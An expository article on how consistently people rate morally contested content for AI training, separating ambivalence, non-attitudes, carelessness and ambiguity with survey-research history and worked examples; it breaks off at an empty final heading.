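# Reliability of human ratings on contested-value content: telling ambivalence from noise

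## What does a rating of contested content measure?

A human rating is a judgement that a person, called a rater, records about a piece of content by scoring it, labelling it or comparing it with something else. One rater might score an AI system's reply from 1 to 5, another might mark a social media post as hateful or not hateful, and a third might choose the better of two replies to the same question. Researchers and AI companies collect large numbers of these ratings, often through websites that pay people for short tasks, and use them to train and test AI models.

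Some items have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example of asking whether an image contains a bird, and contrasts it with asking whether a comment is toxic. Even the bird question can be disputed, and Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, mention disagreement over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Contested-value content is material whose rating depends on moral, political or religious values on which informed people differ. People who rate it often give a different answer when they see the same item again. They may feel torn, have no view, or have clicked the wrong button, and researchers cannot tell which from one rating.

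### How ratings reach an AI model

The main route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers train a model on good example answers, ask raters to compare several of its replies, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its replies highly, and in practice repeat the cycle as new ratings come in. Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

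A common kind of reward model gives each reply a number, R, and links the numbers to the raters' choices like this:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Suppose raters choose reply A over reply B in 70 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The gap is the same whether 70 people would pick A every time and 30 would pick B every time, or 100 people would each pick A on seven days out of ten.

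Developers also use ratings to test models. They commonly merge several raters' labels into one "gold" label, for instance by majority vote, and count how often a model matches it.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI deliberately chose prompts on which the ideal behaviour may be a matter of opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of a series of these prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and their disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec as a result of the comparison.

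Participants also wrote down what a good reply should do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into a public dataset. They describe raters in such settings as weighing values against each other, such as neutrality against guidance. Before release, they removed criteria that nobody could apply, including self-contradictory ones such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". That is reasonable for a scoring guide, but the person who wrote that line may have been careless or may have wanted both things.

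In an invented item of the same kind, a woman tells an AI system that her father has motor neurone disease and wants her help finding out about assisted dying, and she asks what the system thinks. The reply offers sympathy, outlines the law where he lives, explains what palliative care can do, and gives no opinion on whether assisted dying would be right for him. Raters score how appropriate the reply is, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). A rater who believes a dying man has the right to choose may welcome the legal outline, while one who believes it is wrong to help end a life may object to it.

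### Agreement between people, consistency within one person

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same rating. Within-rater inconsistency occurs when one rater gives different ratings to the same or an equivalent item. Researchers measure it by showing the rater the item again after an interval. Test-retest reliability is the extent to which the two ratings match. The table shows two invented sets of scores for the assisted-dying reply, with a month between ratings.

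| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, first occasion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Dataset A, second occasion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Dataset B, first occasion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Dataset B, second occasion | 5 | 1 | 3 |

On each occasion, in both datasets, the average rating is 3 and no two raters agree, so any measure of inter-rater agreement gives the same result. But every rater in Dataset A kept the same score across occasions, while every rater in Dataset B changed theirs, and Rater 1 went from one end of the scale to the other. A developer who wanted to fit a model to each person's values could therefore start from Dataset A but not from Dataset B. The two datasets are identical on the first occasion, so a statistician needs repeated ratings to separate variation between people from variation within each person.

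Researchers usually correct agreement for luck. The best-known correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two sets of labels match and p_e is the share that would match by chance. The correction can matter a great deal. Imagine two raters who each mark 10 posts out of 100 as hateful and never pick the same post. They still match on 80 posts, because both left those 80 alone. Chance alone would give 82, so kappa is slightly below zero. The same formula works when both sets of labels come from one person.

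All of this concerns reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, rather than validity, whether it measures what it is meant to measure. If all three raters took "appropriate" to mean "polite" and scored the assisted-dying reply 5 on both occasions, agreement and consistency would be perfect, but the scores would be worthless as evidence of how the reply handles the moral question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* with a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Ratings can also depend on what raters think the judgement is for. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code forbids.

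Agreement, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of label quality. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) treats a reliable process as necessary but not sufficient for good labels. It adds that low agreement doesn't always mean the labels are bad, since some items have no single right answer.

According to Fleisig and colleagues, researchers used to collect several labels per item, take the average or the majority, and blame disagreement on confusing tasks or poor raters. A newer "perspectivist" school treats disagreement as information, because people's politics, experience and community shape what they see in a text. Plank calls this human label variation and distinguishes it from errors such as lapses of attention. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) report an analysis of two public preference datasets in which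 over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Major public datasets still keep only one label per item.

Fleisig and colleagues admit that the newer school has trouble with quality control, because if disagreement is legitimate, a low agreement score no longer identifies careless raters. They suggest adding control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. These items catch raters who aren't reading, but they can't distinguish an ambivalent rater from one with no opinion, since both will get the easy items right.

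Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, notes that both schools compare different people. Her study instead had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73) but labeled the segments much less consistently (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the inconsistency. One reader of ancient myths is a very small sample, and the labels carried no moral weight, but the study clearly shows someone who knew the scheme thoroughly failing to reproduce their own answers.

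### Five reasons for a changed rating

When a rater's second answer differs from the first, at least five things may have happened.

- Ambivalence is holding strong reasons or feelings both for and against the same thing. A man who longs to emigrate and cannot bear to leave his parents says yes on Monday and no on Thursday.
- A non-attitude, an idea that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse in 1964, is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter. A shopper tells a pollster that the council's drainage plan, which she has never heard of, is "fairly good", and a week later that it is "fairly poor".
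- Carelessness covers slips and lapses of attention. A hotel guest rushing for a taxi ticks 1 on the feedback card, thinking that 1 is the top mark.
- An unclear question leaves people to guess what it means. Asked twice whether a holiday was good, a traveller thinks first of the weather and then of the company.
- In a real change of mind, the person's view itself has moved. A driver who opposed a new cycle lane takes up cycling and now supports it.

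Suppose a rater gives the assisted-dying reply a 4 in March and a 2 in April. We can't tell from the two scores alone why they differ. She may believe both that the father is entitled to the facts and that nobody should help him die, and have given more weight to a different belief each time. She may never have thought about assisted dying. She may have skimmed the reply in April, or read "appropriate" as "accurate" in March and as "kind" in April. Her own father may have fallen ill between the two ratings.

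People's answers can change even when their opinions haven't. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams OpenAI funded found public opinion changing often, "even day-to-day", and suggests that this bears on how frequently to consult people. Asking more often makes sense if opinions are really changing, but if much of the change comes from ambivalence or guesswork, more frequent surveys will mostly record more of the same fluctuation.

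### How rarely anyone asks twice

For *Consistency is Key* (2023, revised 2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language and computing. Of more than 80,000 papers, 56 (less than 0.07%) reported how well raters agreed with themselves. This fraction somewhat overstates the neglect because, as the researchers acknowledge, many of those papers have no use for such a check. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation, and one concerned abusive language. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out the interval between ratings, and most of the others repeated the items within the same session, when raters may remember their earlier answers. No paper considered that inconsistency might be informative in itself.

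One reason is that repeating items takes time and money, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes. The paper adds that longer sessions make raters more tired and distracted, which distorts what the researcher wants to measure.

Abercrombie and colleagues also had sixteen raters label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later. The raters gave the same label 74.2% of the time. They were no less consistent on offensive language (74.4%), a socially charged task, than on judging whether one sentence follows from another (72.6%). The researchers had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed, which probably lowered the figures. But these are raw percentages for tasks with two or three possible labels, so guessing alone would produce a fair number of matches.

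Preference data show something similar. After three days, ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 choices between two AI replies to their own past questions. They favoured the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models on only the "much better" choices, which gives a cleaner test but excludes people who were torn as well as people who didn't care.

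### What a second rating could expose

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, give the fullest recent account of what goes wrong in rating work. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers experienced in such work. When discussing whether raters were checked for consistency with themselves, one researcher said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." The paper identifies five sources of problems. Error means the rater did not follow the instructions. Ambiguity means the instructions leave the right rating open. Impossibility means the item contains too little information. Subjectivity means the rating depends on the rater's values, beliefs or assumptions. Identity means the wrong kind of rater did the work, as when an AI model fills in a survey of human preferences.

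A second rating by the same person exposes some of these problems better than others. Haphazard errors seldom repeat, so they show up as changes, but a rater who has misread the instructions will make the same mistake twice. Ambiguity shows up only if the rater resolves it differently each time. Similarly, an item that is impossible to rate shows up only if the rater's answer changes, so Harvey and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy, which is to let raters say that they cannot rate it. A second rating will mostly fail to reveal a rater who is not who they are supposed to be, and an impostor may even look more consistent than a genuine rater. In Shvets's study, the AI models reproduced their own labels far better than the human did, although she left almost no time between the models' runs.

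Harvey and colleagues advise measuring test-retest reliability alongside inter-rater agreement to tell ambiguity from subjectivity. On their reading, which Abercrombie and colleagues also propose, raters who disagree with each other but repeat their own answers have different perspectives, while raters who also change their own answers face an ambiguous or difficult item, or are doing poor work. When Abercrombie and colleagues had two specialists sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, the sorting was not significantly related to either kind of agreement (p = 0.26). This was a weak test of the idea, because the specialists could barely agree with each other on some of the tasks.

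Assuming that a person's values all favor the same rating is a problem for contested-value content, because it means attributing inconsistent ratings to something other than values. A rater who holds two strong, conflicting convictions about assisted dying, and scores the same reply 4 and then 2, would be grouped with raters who found the question confusing or weren't paying attention.

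## Do people who change their answers hold an opinion?

Researchers at the University of Michigan asked the same American adults the same questions about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed their answers between interviews. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse concluded that large parts of the public had no real opinion on these issues and were answering more or less at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes. Other political scientists replied that the questions were at fault, and the debate continues.

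### Converse's coin-tossers

On a typical issue, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse had no repeated interviews with congressmen, but he inferred from their votes that about 90% would have taken the same side both times.

A correlation measures stability more finely. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second. The correlation between 1956 and 1958 answers was only 0.24 on whether private business, rather than the government, should "handle" matters such as electricity and housing. People were steadier on school desegregation. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, compared the 1958 and 1960 answers of people who had taken a side in 1956. The correlations were 0.37 for electricity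 and housing and 0.56 for school desegregation, using a measure (gamma) that tends to give higher figures than Converse's.

Converse's results don't fit the explanation that people had changed their minds. He could predict people's 1960 answers from their 1956 answers as well as he could from their 1958 answers. If people had kept changing their minds, the correlation should have fallen over time. For example, if the correlation over two years is 0.4 and the next two years bring as much change again, the correlation over four years should be about 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The overall split of opinion had also barely moved, as Smith points out, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly.

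Converse could think of only two simple explanations for this pattern. One was that some people deliberately switched sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsense. The other, his "black and white" model, was that one group held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random.

Suppose that, of 100 people in the model, 30 have a fixed opinion and 70 answer by tossing a coin. In the second interview, all 30 repeat their answer and so do 35 of the coin-tossers, by chance, so 65 people give the same answer twice. The correlation between the two interviews is 0.30 however long the gap, because the fixed group never changes its answers and the others toss again each time.

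The model also predicts how answers in the second and third interviews should correlate. The 35 people who switched sides between the first two interviews must all be coin-tossers, so their second and third answers should not correlate. The 65 who didn't switch are a mixture of 30 with fixed opinions and 35 coin-tossers who happened to give the same answer twice, so their correlation should be 30/65, or about 0.46. For the actual survey question about power and housing, Converse predicted correlations of 0.00 and 0.47. He found 0.004 and 0.49.

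The model fits very well, but on only one question, which Converse had picked as the most likely to suit it. The subject was remote from most people's lives, and little had happened in those years to change the minds of those who cared about it. The model fitted the other questions less well. Converse supposed that a small third group had really changed their minds on those issues, but he admitted that no clear mathematical test could confirm this.

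In a footnote, Converse considered whether ambivalence could explain the random answers, since someone who understood an issue well but was evenly torn would also answer at random. He called this explanation "patently absurd" for the question about power and housing, because it would require one group to be completely certain and everyone else to be "in perfect and exquisite conflict", with nobody leaning 60–40 or 80–20. He was probably right about that question, since few people agonise over who should run the electricity supply. But he conceded that he could not decisively rule out ambivalence for issues that departed from the model, such as school desegregation, which is much closer to contested-value content.

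He also saw a possible way to tell the two explanations apart. A slight rewording should move a torn person towards one side, but someone with no opinion should keep answering at random.

### Achen's reply

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalysed the Michigan interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimated how much error the vague questions and answer categories had introduced, and attributed almost all the inconsistency to it. According to Smith, after researchers of this school corrected for such error, the correlation between people's underlying opinions at different interviews was usually above 0.90.

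The power and housing question shows how a person with a fixed opinion could seem to have none. It covers both electricity and housing, and the word "handle" is vague. Smith imagines someone who wants private electricity companies under a strict regulator, and private housing with some public housing for the poor. That person could strongly agree one day because they were thinking of who owns the companies, and strongly disagree the next because they were thinking of the safeguards.

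The two accounts are hard to separate because of a simple relation:

observed correlation = stability of the opinion × reliability of the question

Stability here is the correlation between what people really think on the two occasions. Reliability is the share of the variation in their answers that comes from real differences of opinion, and the rest is error. The errors make the answers more spread out, but if they are unrelated to each other and to people's opinions, they add nothing to what the two sets of answers have in common. The observed correlation therefore falls in proportion to the reliability. (This version assumes that the question is equally reliable both times.)

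Suppose the observed correlation is 0.40. On Achen's account, everyone may have a perfectly stable opinion and the question may have a reliability of 0.40, which gives 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40. On Converse's account, 40% of people may have a fixed opinion, which the question measures perfectly, while the other 60% answer at random, which gives 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.40. Both accounts predict 0.40 again after four years, so the flat correlations that ruled out steady drift cannot show which is right.

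A third interview allows a statistician to estimate reliability separately, under certain assumptions. But the estimate treats any fluctuation that doesn't carry over to the next interview as error, including a coin-toss answer, a misreading of the question, or an answer from someone who was torn. Smith notes that Achen acknowledged including every source of "observation error". Achen's figures show how much of the inconsistency was short-lived, but they don't show that the questions caused it.

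### Is it the question or the person?

If people without opinions caused the inconsistency, one might expect the least educated and least interested respondents to give the least consistent answers. Achen found no such relationship in the Michigan data, and neither did Robert Erikson in 1979 or Smith when he repeated the analysis. These findings were the best evidence for attributing the inconsistency to the questions.

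Converse thought researchers should look at interest in particular issues rather than in politics generally, because one person cares about race and another about foreign aid. People who had raised a subject unprompted during their interviews gave much more stable answers on it, approaching the stability of party loyalty. He also argued that reliability depends on the people answering as well as the question, since the same question can work very well for one group and fail completely for another.

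Smith compares results from a later panel in which people rated how warmly they felt towards various politicians. For Edward Kennedy, the correlations between earlier and later ratings were 0.72 over two years and 0.67 over four. For Henry Jackson, a much less famous senator, they were 0.45 and 0.34. The questions differed only in the name, so vague wording can't explain the gap. Converse's explanation is that more people had no real view of Jackson, and Smith finds this more plausible than a real change of opinion. Another possibility is that most people felt much the same as each other about Jackson, since a correlation also falls when people's real views differ less.

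Taken literally, Converse's model also conflicts with some of the evidence. If everyone who switches sides is answering at random, switchers' answers on one issue should be unrelated to their answers on others. Erikson found an average gamma of 0.29 between switchers' answers to different questions, compared with 0.60 for people who hadn't switched. Smith compared people's answers on power and housing, the issues where the model fitted best, with their answers on other domestic issues. The average association was about 0.1 for switchers and over 0.4 for everyone else, so switchers' answers were close to random but not completely so. Smith concluded that people fall along a continuum from empty guesses to settled convictions, with no sharp line between having an opinion and not having one.

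*The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) found that older people and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers. The effects of question features were harder to establish. This suggests that reliability depends partly on the respondent, though people may give unreliable answers either because they have no view or because they find the wording hard.

### Averaging many questions

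Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived Achen's side of the argument in 2008. They averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the economy, and found that the averages were much more stable than the individual answers. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, saw the same effect in a 1972–76 American panel. The correlation between responses four years apart was 0.43 for a single economic question and 0.61 for an average of four.

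Averaging works because errors partly cancel out. One misread question may push someone's score to the left and another may push it to the right, while whatever the questions have in common pushes the same way every time. If each question has reliability r, and all of them measure the same thing with unrelated errors, an average of k questions has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.40, four questions give 0.73 and twenty-five give 0.94.

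The trouble is that the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the errors. Freeder and colleagues write a person's answer as

y = ŷ + u + v + pw

where ŷ is the true attitude, u is error from the question, and v is variation in which considerations (reasons or feelings for one side or the other) happen to come to mind. The last term, pw, is extra noise that applies only to people who don't know where the parties stand. Averaging reduces all three kinds of noise at once. The researchers say that measuring each one's share would mean eliminating the others, which would be difficult.

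A stable average also cannot show that someone had a view on any single question. In a hypothetical public, nobody has thought about any of 25 economic questions. Half lean vaguely to the left and give the left-wing answer to each question with a probability of 0.6. The other half lean to the right and give it with a probability of 0.4. On any one question, people repeat their answer only 52% of the time, and the correlation between interviews is only 0.04. Averaging all 25 answers raises the correlation to 0.51. The average reflects a lean that each person does have, although no one has an opinion on any of the 25 questions.

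Similarly, a rater's average over fifty replies may be a reliable sign that she is stricter than other people about what an AI system should say, but it can't show whether she has a view about the assisted-dying reply.

### Knowing what goes with what

Freeder and colleagues thought earlier tests had failed because general political knowledge was a poor guide to who had stable opinions. They instead looked at whether people knew which positions go together, for instance that the party in favour of higher taxes on the rich also tends to favour government health insurance. They measured this by checking whether people placed the parties or candidates correctly relative to each other on an issue in both interviews.

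In the 1972–76 panel, people who made all four placements correctly on economic issues had very stable scores, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.36 for people who got none right, even though the researchers had averaged the four answers to reduce error. General knowledge made much less difference, with correlations of 0.57 in the bottom fifth and 0.67 in the top fifth. Across six American and British sets of interviews, the average correlation was 0.82 for people with all four placements right and 0.34 for those with none.

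Adding questions hardly helped the people who had placed nobody correctly. The researchers also compared people with different levels of general knowledge on the 25-question economic scale that Ansolabehere and his colleagues had used. Going from one question to all 25 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.52 in the least knowledgeable fifth and from 0.49 to 0.86 in the most knowledgeable fifth.

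If vague questions were the main problem, they should have affected both people who know where the parties stand and people who don't. Freeder and colleagues also compared each person's answers across issues, and found that the same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they had placed the parties correctly on it. This suggests that the difference between the groups isn't just that one is more attentive. The researchers estimate that only 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

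This is strong evidence that much of the instability comes from people rather than the wording, but weaker evidence that those people have no opinion, because ambivalence would also make a person's answers unstable. A stable answer doesn't have to reflect a person's own conviction, either. On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it gave unstable answers, so Freeder and colleagues suspect that many people with stable answers are following their party. Some may even use the party's position to make up an answer on the spot, and make up the same one next time.

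The 20–40% figure comes mainly from economic policy and doesn't apply to all contested-value content. On abortion and a few other issues, even people who couldn't say where the parties stood held moderately stable views, and people who disagreed with their own party also held stable views.

### Opinions about laws that don't exist

The most direct way to find out whether people answer without an opinion is to ask about something they can't have an opinion on. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked people around Cincinnati about a law the researchers had invented, and 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and 26–31% offered an opinion. Smith, who reports both results, adds that many people dislike saying "don't know" because it seems to admit ignorance.

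These people may not have been answering at random. Schuman and Presser asked about the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many people seem to have supported it because they guessed from its name that it was meant to curb inflation, which they wanted. They had a real opinion about inflation but misunderstood what the law did. Smith thinks that such guesses were common in studies of this kind, and that some people picked an answer to avoid admitting they didn't know.

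Someone who guesses what a law does from its name will probably make the same guess next month and give the same rating, which will look like a settled opinion. Even people who understand nothing in the question may repeat an answer out of habit, such as agreeing with whatever they hear or choosing the middle of the scale. Converse, who had compared answers from people without opinions to coin flips, later accepted that the coin might be biased. The more biased it is, the more often these people will give the same answer twice.

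Not knowing the facts doesn't prove that someone lacks an opinion, either. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of people had a view on how important it was to balance the federal budget, although 25% didn't know whether it was balanced at the time. But as Smith says, a free-market conservative can oppose raising the minimum wage on principle without knowing its current level. In the same way, a rater can believe that it is always wrong to help someone die without knowing the law on assisted dying.

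People who do have an opinion may not bother to consult it. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means answering with the least effort that will pass. Someone satisficing might choose the first acceptable option on a list or give everything the same score. When Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin had people rate thirteen things, 42% gave at least nine of them the same rating. A rater who gives every reply a 3 both times will be perfectly consistent, whatever she thinks of the replies.

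### Who says "don't know"?

An easy remedy is to let people say that they don't know. Many more do when the question explicitly offers that option. In a 1978 American survey that asked people how liberal or conservative they were, 4.7% said "don't know" without the option and 22.4% said it with the option. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, the share typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points.

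If these extra people had been answering at random, including them should have made the links between answers much weaker. Smith reports that in the 1978 survey, including them weakened the links between people's self-description and seven of eight related opinions, but only by an average of 0.025.

Some people who decline to take a side later answer quite consistently. On school integration, the gamma between the 1958 and 1960 answers was 0.41 among those who took no side in 1956 and 0.56 among those who did. On power and housing, the corresponding gammas were 0.15 and 0.37. Some of those who took no side may have formed an opinion after 1956, as Smith allows, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who say "don't know" will never have one.

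Krosnick argues that researchers should discourage "don't know" answers, because they give people who have a view an easy way to avoid working it out. He and his colleagues found that people's stated preferences between candidates predicted their votes better when interviewers discouraged that answer.

A "don't know" option also removes people who are torn. Smith found that, among people who took no side in the Michigan surveys, an average of 34% in 1956 and 41% in 1960 were undecided, while most of the others said they had no opinion. On power and housing in 1958, 29% of the undecided were very interested in politics and 23% had been to college, compared with 16% and 4% of those with no opinion. Converse had nevertheless counted the undecided as having no opinion when he fitted his model. In a Taiwanese survey about abortion, researchers looked at women's answers to six related questions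 and judged that about three-quarters of the "don't know" answers came from ambivalence.

Harvey and colleagues advise letting raters say that they cannot rate an item. If that is the only such option, a rater who is torn over assisted dying and a rater who has never thought about it may both choose it. The Michigan interviewers avoided this problem by putting "not sure, it depends" on the answer card and recording "no opinion" separately.

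## How can a person with firm values answer inconsistently?

Vincent Sartori could not decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He told the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild that most rich people did not deserve their money, but he also resented "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, use his case to argue that both sides of the dispute over unstable answers had overlooked conflicting views within one person. Sartori had too many views on the subject to be one of Converse's random answerers, but because those views conflicted, he had no single true opinion that a clearer question could have captured.

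Their own account rests on three assumptions. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. When asked a question, they average whichever considerations come to mind. Which ones come to mind is partly random, though those they have thought about recently are more likely to.

One teacher whose interviews Zaller and Feldman studied said emphatically in May 1987 that the government should spend more because the schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted spending cut because the government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools at all. The teacher may have changed their mind, but Zaller and Feldman think it more likely that the teacher held both convictions all along and happened to answer from a different one each time.

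### Drawing a few reasons at a time

Suppose a rater has to say whether the assisted-dying reply is acceptable, and 60% of her considerations favour "acceptable". She thinks a dying man is entitled to know the law, for example, but she also worries that a neutral summary makes assisted dying sound ordinary. Five considerations come to mind and she goes with the majority, which is what averaging amounts to when the reasons carry equal weight and the answer is yes or no. The chance that at least three of the five are favourable is

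10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If a rater has a 0.68 chance of answering "acceptable" each time she sees an item, the chance that she gives the same answer twice, whether "acceptable" or "unacceptable", is 0.68² + 0.32², or about 0.56. That is only slightly higher than the 0.5 she would get by tossing a coin, although her views haven't changed.

| Considerations in favour | Number that come to mind | Says "acceptable" | Repeats her earlier answer |
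|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 60% | 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 60% | 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 80% | 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 80% | 25 | over 99% | over 99% |

A person can therefore be consistent because her considerations mostly agree, or because she calls many of them to mind each time. So Zaller and Feldman expected more consistent answers from people who follow politics, and on issues close to everyday life. Later studies that tested people's factual knowledge did find that politically aware people answered more consistently, although early studies of education and interest had not.

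A public made up entirely of such people can also produce the numbers that Converse attributed to random answering. Suppose half the people have about 77% of their considerations on one side of an issue, the other half have about 77% on the other side, and everyone answers from the first consideration that comes to mind. Their answers would have about the same stability and correlations as those of the public in which 30% have a fixed opinion and 70% toss a coin. A researcher who asks a yes-or-no question in three interviews can't tell the two publics apart, even though everyone in the first has a definite leaning and most people in the second have none.

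### What people had on their minds

Zaller and Feldman used telephone interviews to find out what people were thinking as they answered. 457 Americans took part in May 1987, and 360 of them took part again in June. The questions were about guaranteed jobs and living standards, aid to Black Americans, and the level of government services. Interviewers asked half the people, chosen at random, to answer each question and then say exactly what had gone through their minds. They asked the other half to say what came to mind about each side of the question before answering it. Trained staff then recorded which side each remark favoured.

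Between 36% and 48% of people who explained their answers afterwards showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue, compared with about 75% of those who stopped to think first. Zaller and Feldman consider the lower figures an underestimate, since people who have just given an answer will mainly mention the reasons for it. But the higher figure may well be an overestimate, because the interviewers had asked about each side in turn, which encourages people to say something in favour of both. People also counted as conflicted if they made just one remark on each side, or a single comment such as "That's a tough question", so someone who firmly supports job guarantees but complains about red tape would qualify. The interviews show that mixed considerations are very common, but a deep conflict of values is probably much rarer.

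The next step was to see whether people with mixed considerations changed their answers more. The researchers gave each person a consistency score, based on everything they had said in both interviews:

|liberal remarks − conservative remarks| / (liberal + conservative + ambivalent remarks)

Someone who made three liberal remarks and one conservative one would score 2/4, or 0.5. The table shows how many of the people who explained themselves after answering took the same side in both interviews.

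| | Job guarantees | Government services | Aid to Black Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks evenly split (score 0) | 50% of 7 people | 59% of 11 | 57% of 7 |
| Remarks all on one side (score 1) | 91% of 63 people | 87% of 54 | 96% of 71 |

The evenly split groups were tiny, but they changed their answers close to 50% of the time, much as the theory predicts. The pattern was weaker among people who had stopped to think first. People whose remarks all favoured one side still changed their answers 12% to 27% of the time, though in theory they never should have. Zaller and Feldman attribute this to coding errors, since the staff disagreed on 10–15% of cases when they checked each other's work.

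A more serious problem with the table is that people who explain an answer they have just given usually offer reasons that support it. Someone who says yes in May and no in June will therefore give opposing explanations and get a low consistency score, whatever made them switch. The people who stopped to think first are a fairer test, because they made their remarks before answering. Among them, more consistent remarks still went with more stable answers, significantly so on two of the three issues.

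### Conflict that people don't notice

Zaller and Feldman found that the consistency score barely predicted who would change their answer when it was calculated from a single interview. They concluded that the most important conflict appears between interviews and that people are often unaware of it. Once the teacher was thinking about failing schools, the complaint about big government didn't come to mind, and the teacher felt no conflict at either interview. A sceptic could reply that the score works only when it includes the reasons people gave at the second interview, which are not independent of the second answer. The interviews can't settle this. But if Zaller and Feldman are right, a rater may sincerely report being sure of her answer in March and be just as sure of the opposite answer in April.

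Making people think harder did not steady their answers, though one might expect it to by bringing more considerations to mind. Among the less politically aware, the correlation between May and June answers on job guarantees was 0.68 for people who answered in the usual way and 0.45 for people who had to stop and think. The comparison isn't fair, because only the usual version of the question let people say that they had no interest in the issue. Among the least aware, 38% gave no opinion in that version and 4% in the other, so the usual version had filtered out many people with little to say.

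Even so, the drop may be partly real. In a series of experiments, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that asking people to give reasons for their attitudes made those attitudes worse predictors of behavior, especially among people who knew little about the subject. They argue that people asked for reasons think of arguments that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings, so their answers reflect an unrepresentative sample of their thoughts and feelings. A developer who asks raters to justify each score may get better explanations without steadier scores.

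### Pushing one side forward

If answers depend on what comes to mind, a reminder of one side should shift them predictably toward that side. Suppose that, just before rating the reply, our rater hears a news report about a family who pressed an elderly relative to end her life. The risk of family pressure now takes up one of the rater's five places, so at least three of the other four considerations must be favourable for her to say "acceptable". This lowers the chance that she says it from 68% to 48%. A story about a man who died in agony while waiting for a court ruling would have raised it to 82%.

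The same news report would lower the chance of a favourable answer from 94% to 82% for a rater with 80% favourable considerations. It would not affect a rater whose considerations all pointed the same way, because the objection would still be outnumbered four to one. It also would not affect someone who answered purely at random, as Converse expected, though people without an opinion may take a hint, as they did from the name of the Monetary Control Act.

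Zaller and Feldman collect evidence for such effects. In a classic experiment, Roman Catholics gave answers closer to church teaching, on birth control for instance, if the researchers had first reminded them of their religion. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among Black Americans at 37%, while a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards put it at 23%. The *Post* had used Black interviewers, who told respondents that the study was about the attitudes of Black Americans. This reminder may have brought different considerations to mind, or respondents may have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. Zaller and Feldman accept that the second explanation, deliberate misreporting, would not fit their theory.

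They also cite experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, in which earlier questions swayed people who had mixed feelings about an issue they cared about, but not other people. This is the best evidence that ambivalence makes people easy to sway. However, Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that changing how questions framed an issue changed the pattern of support in only two of the four areas he examined.

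### Preferences made on the spot

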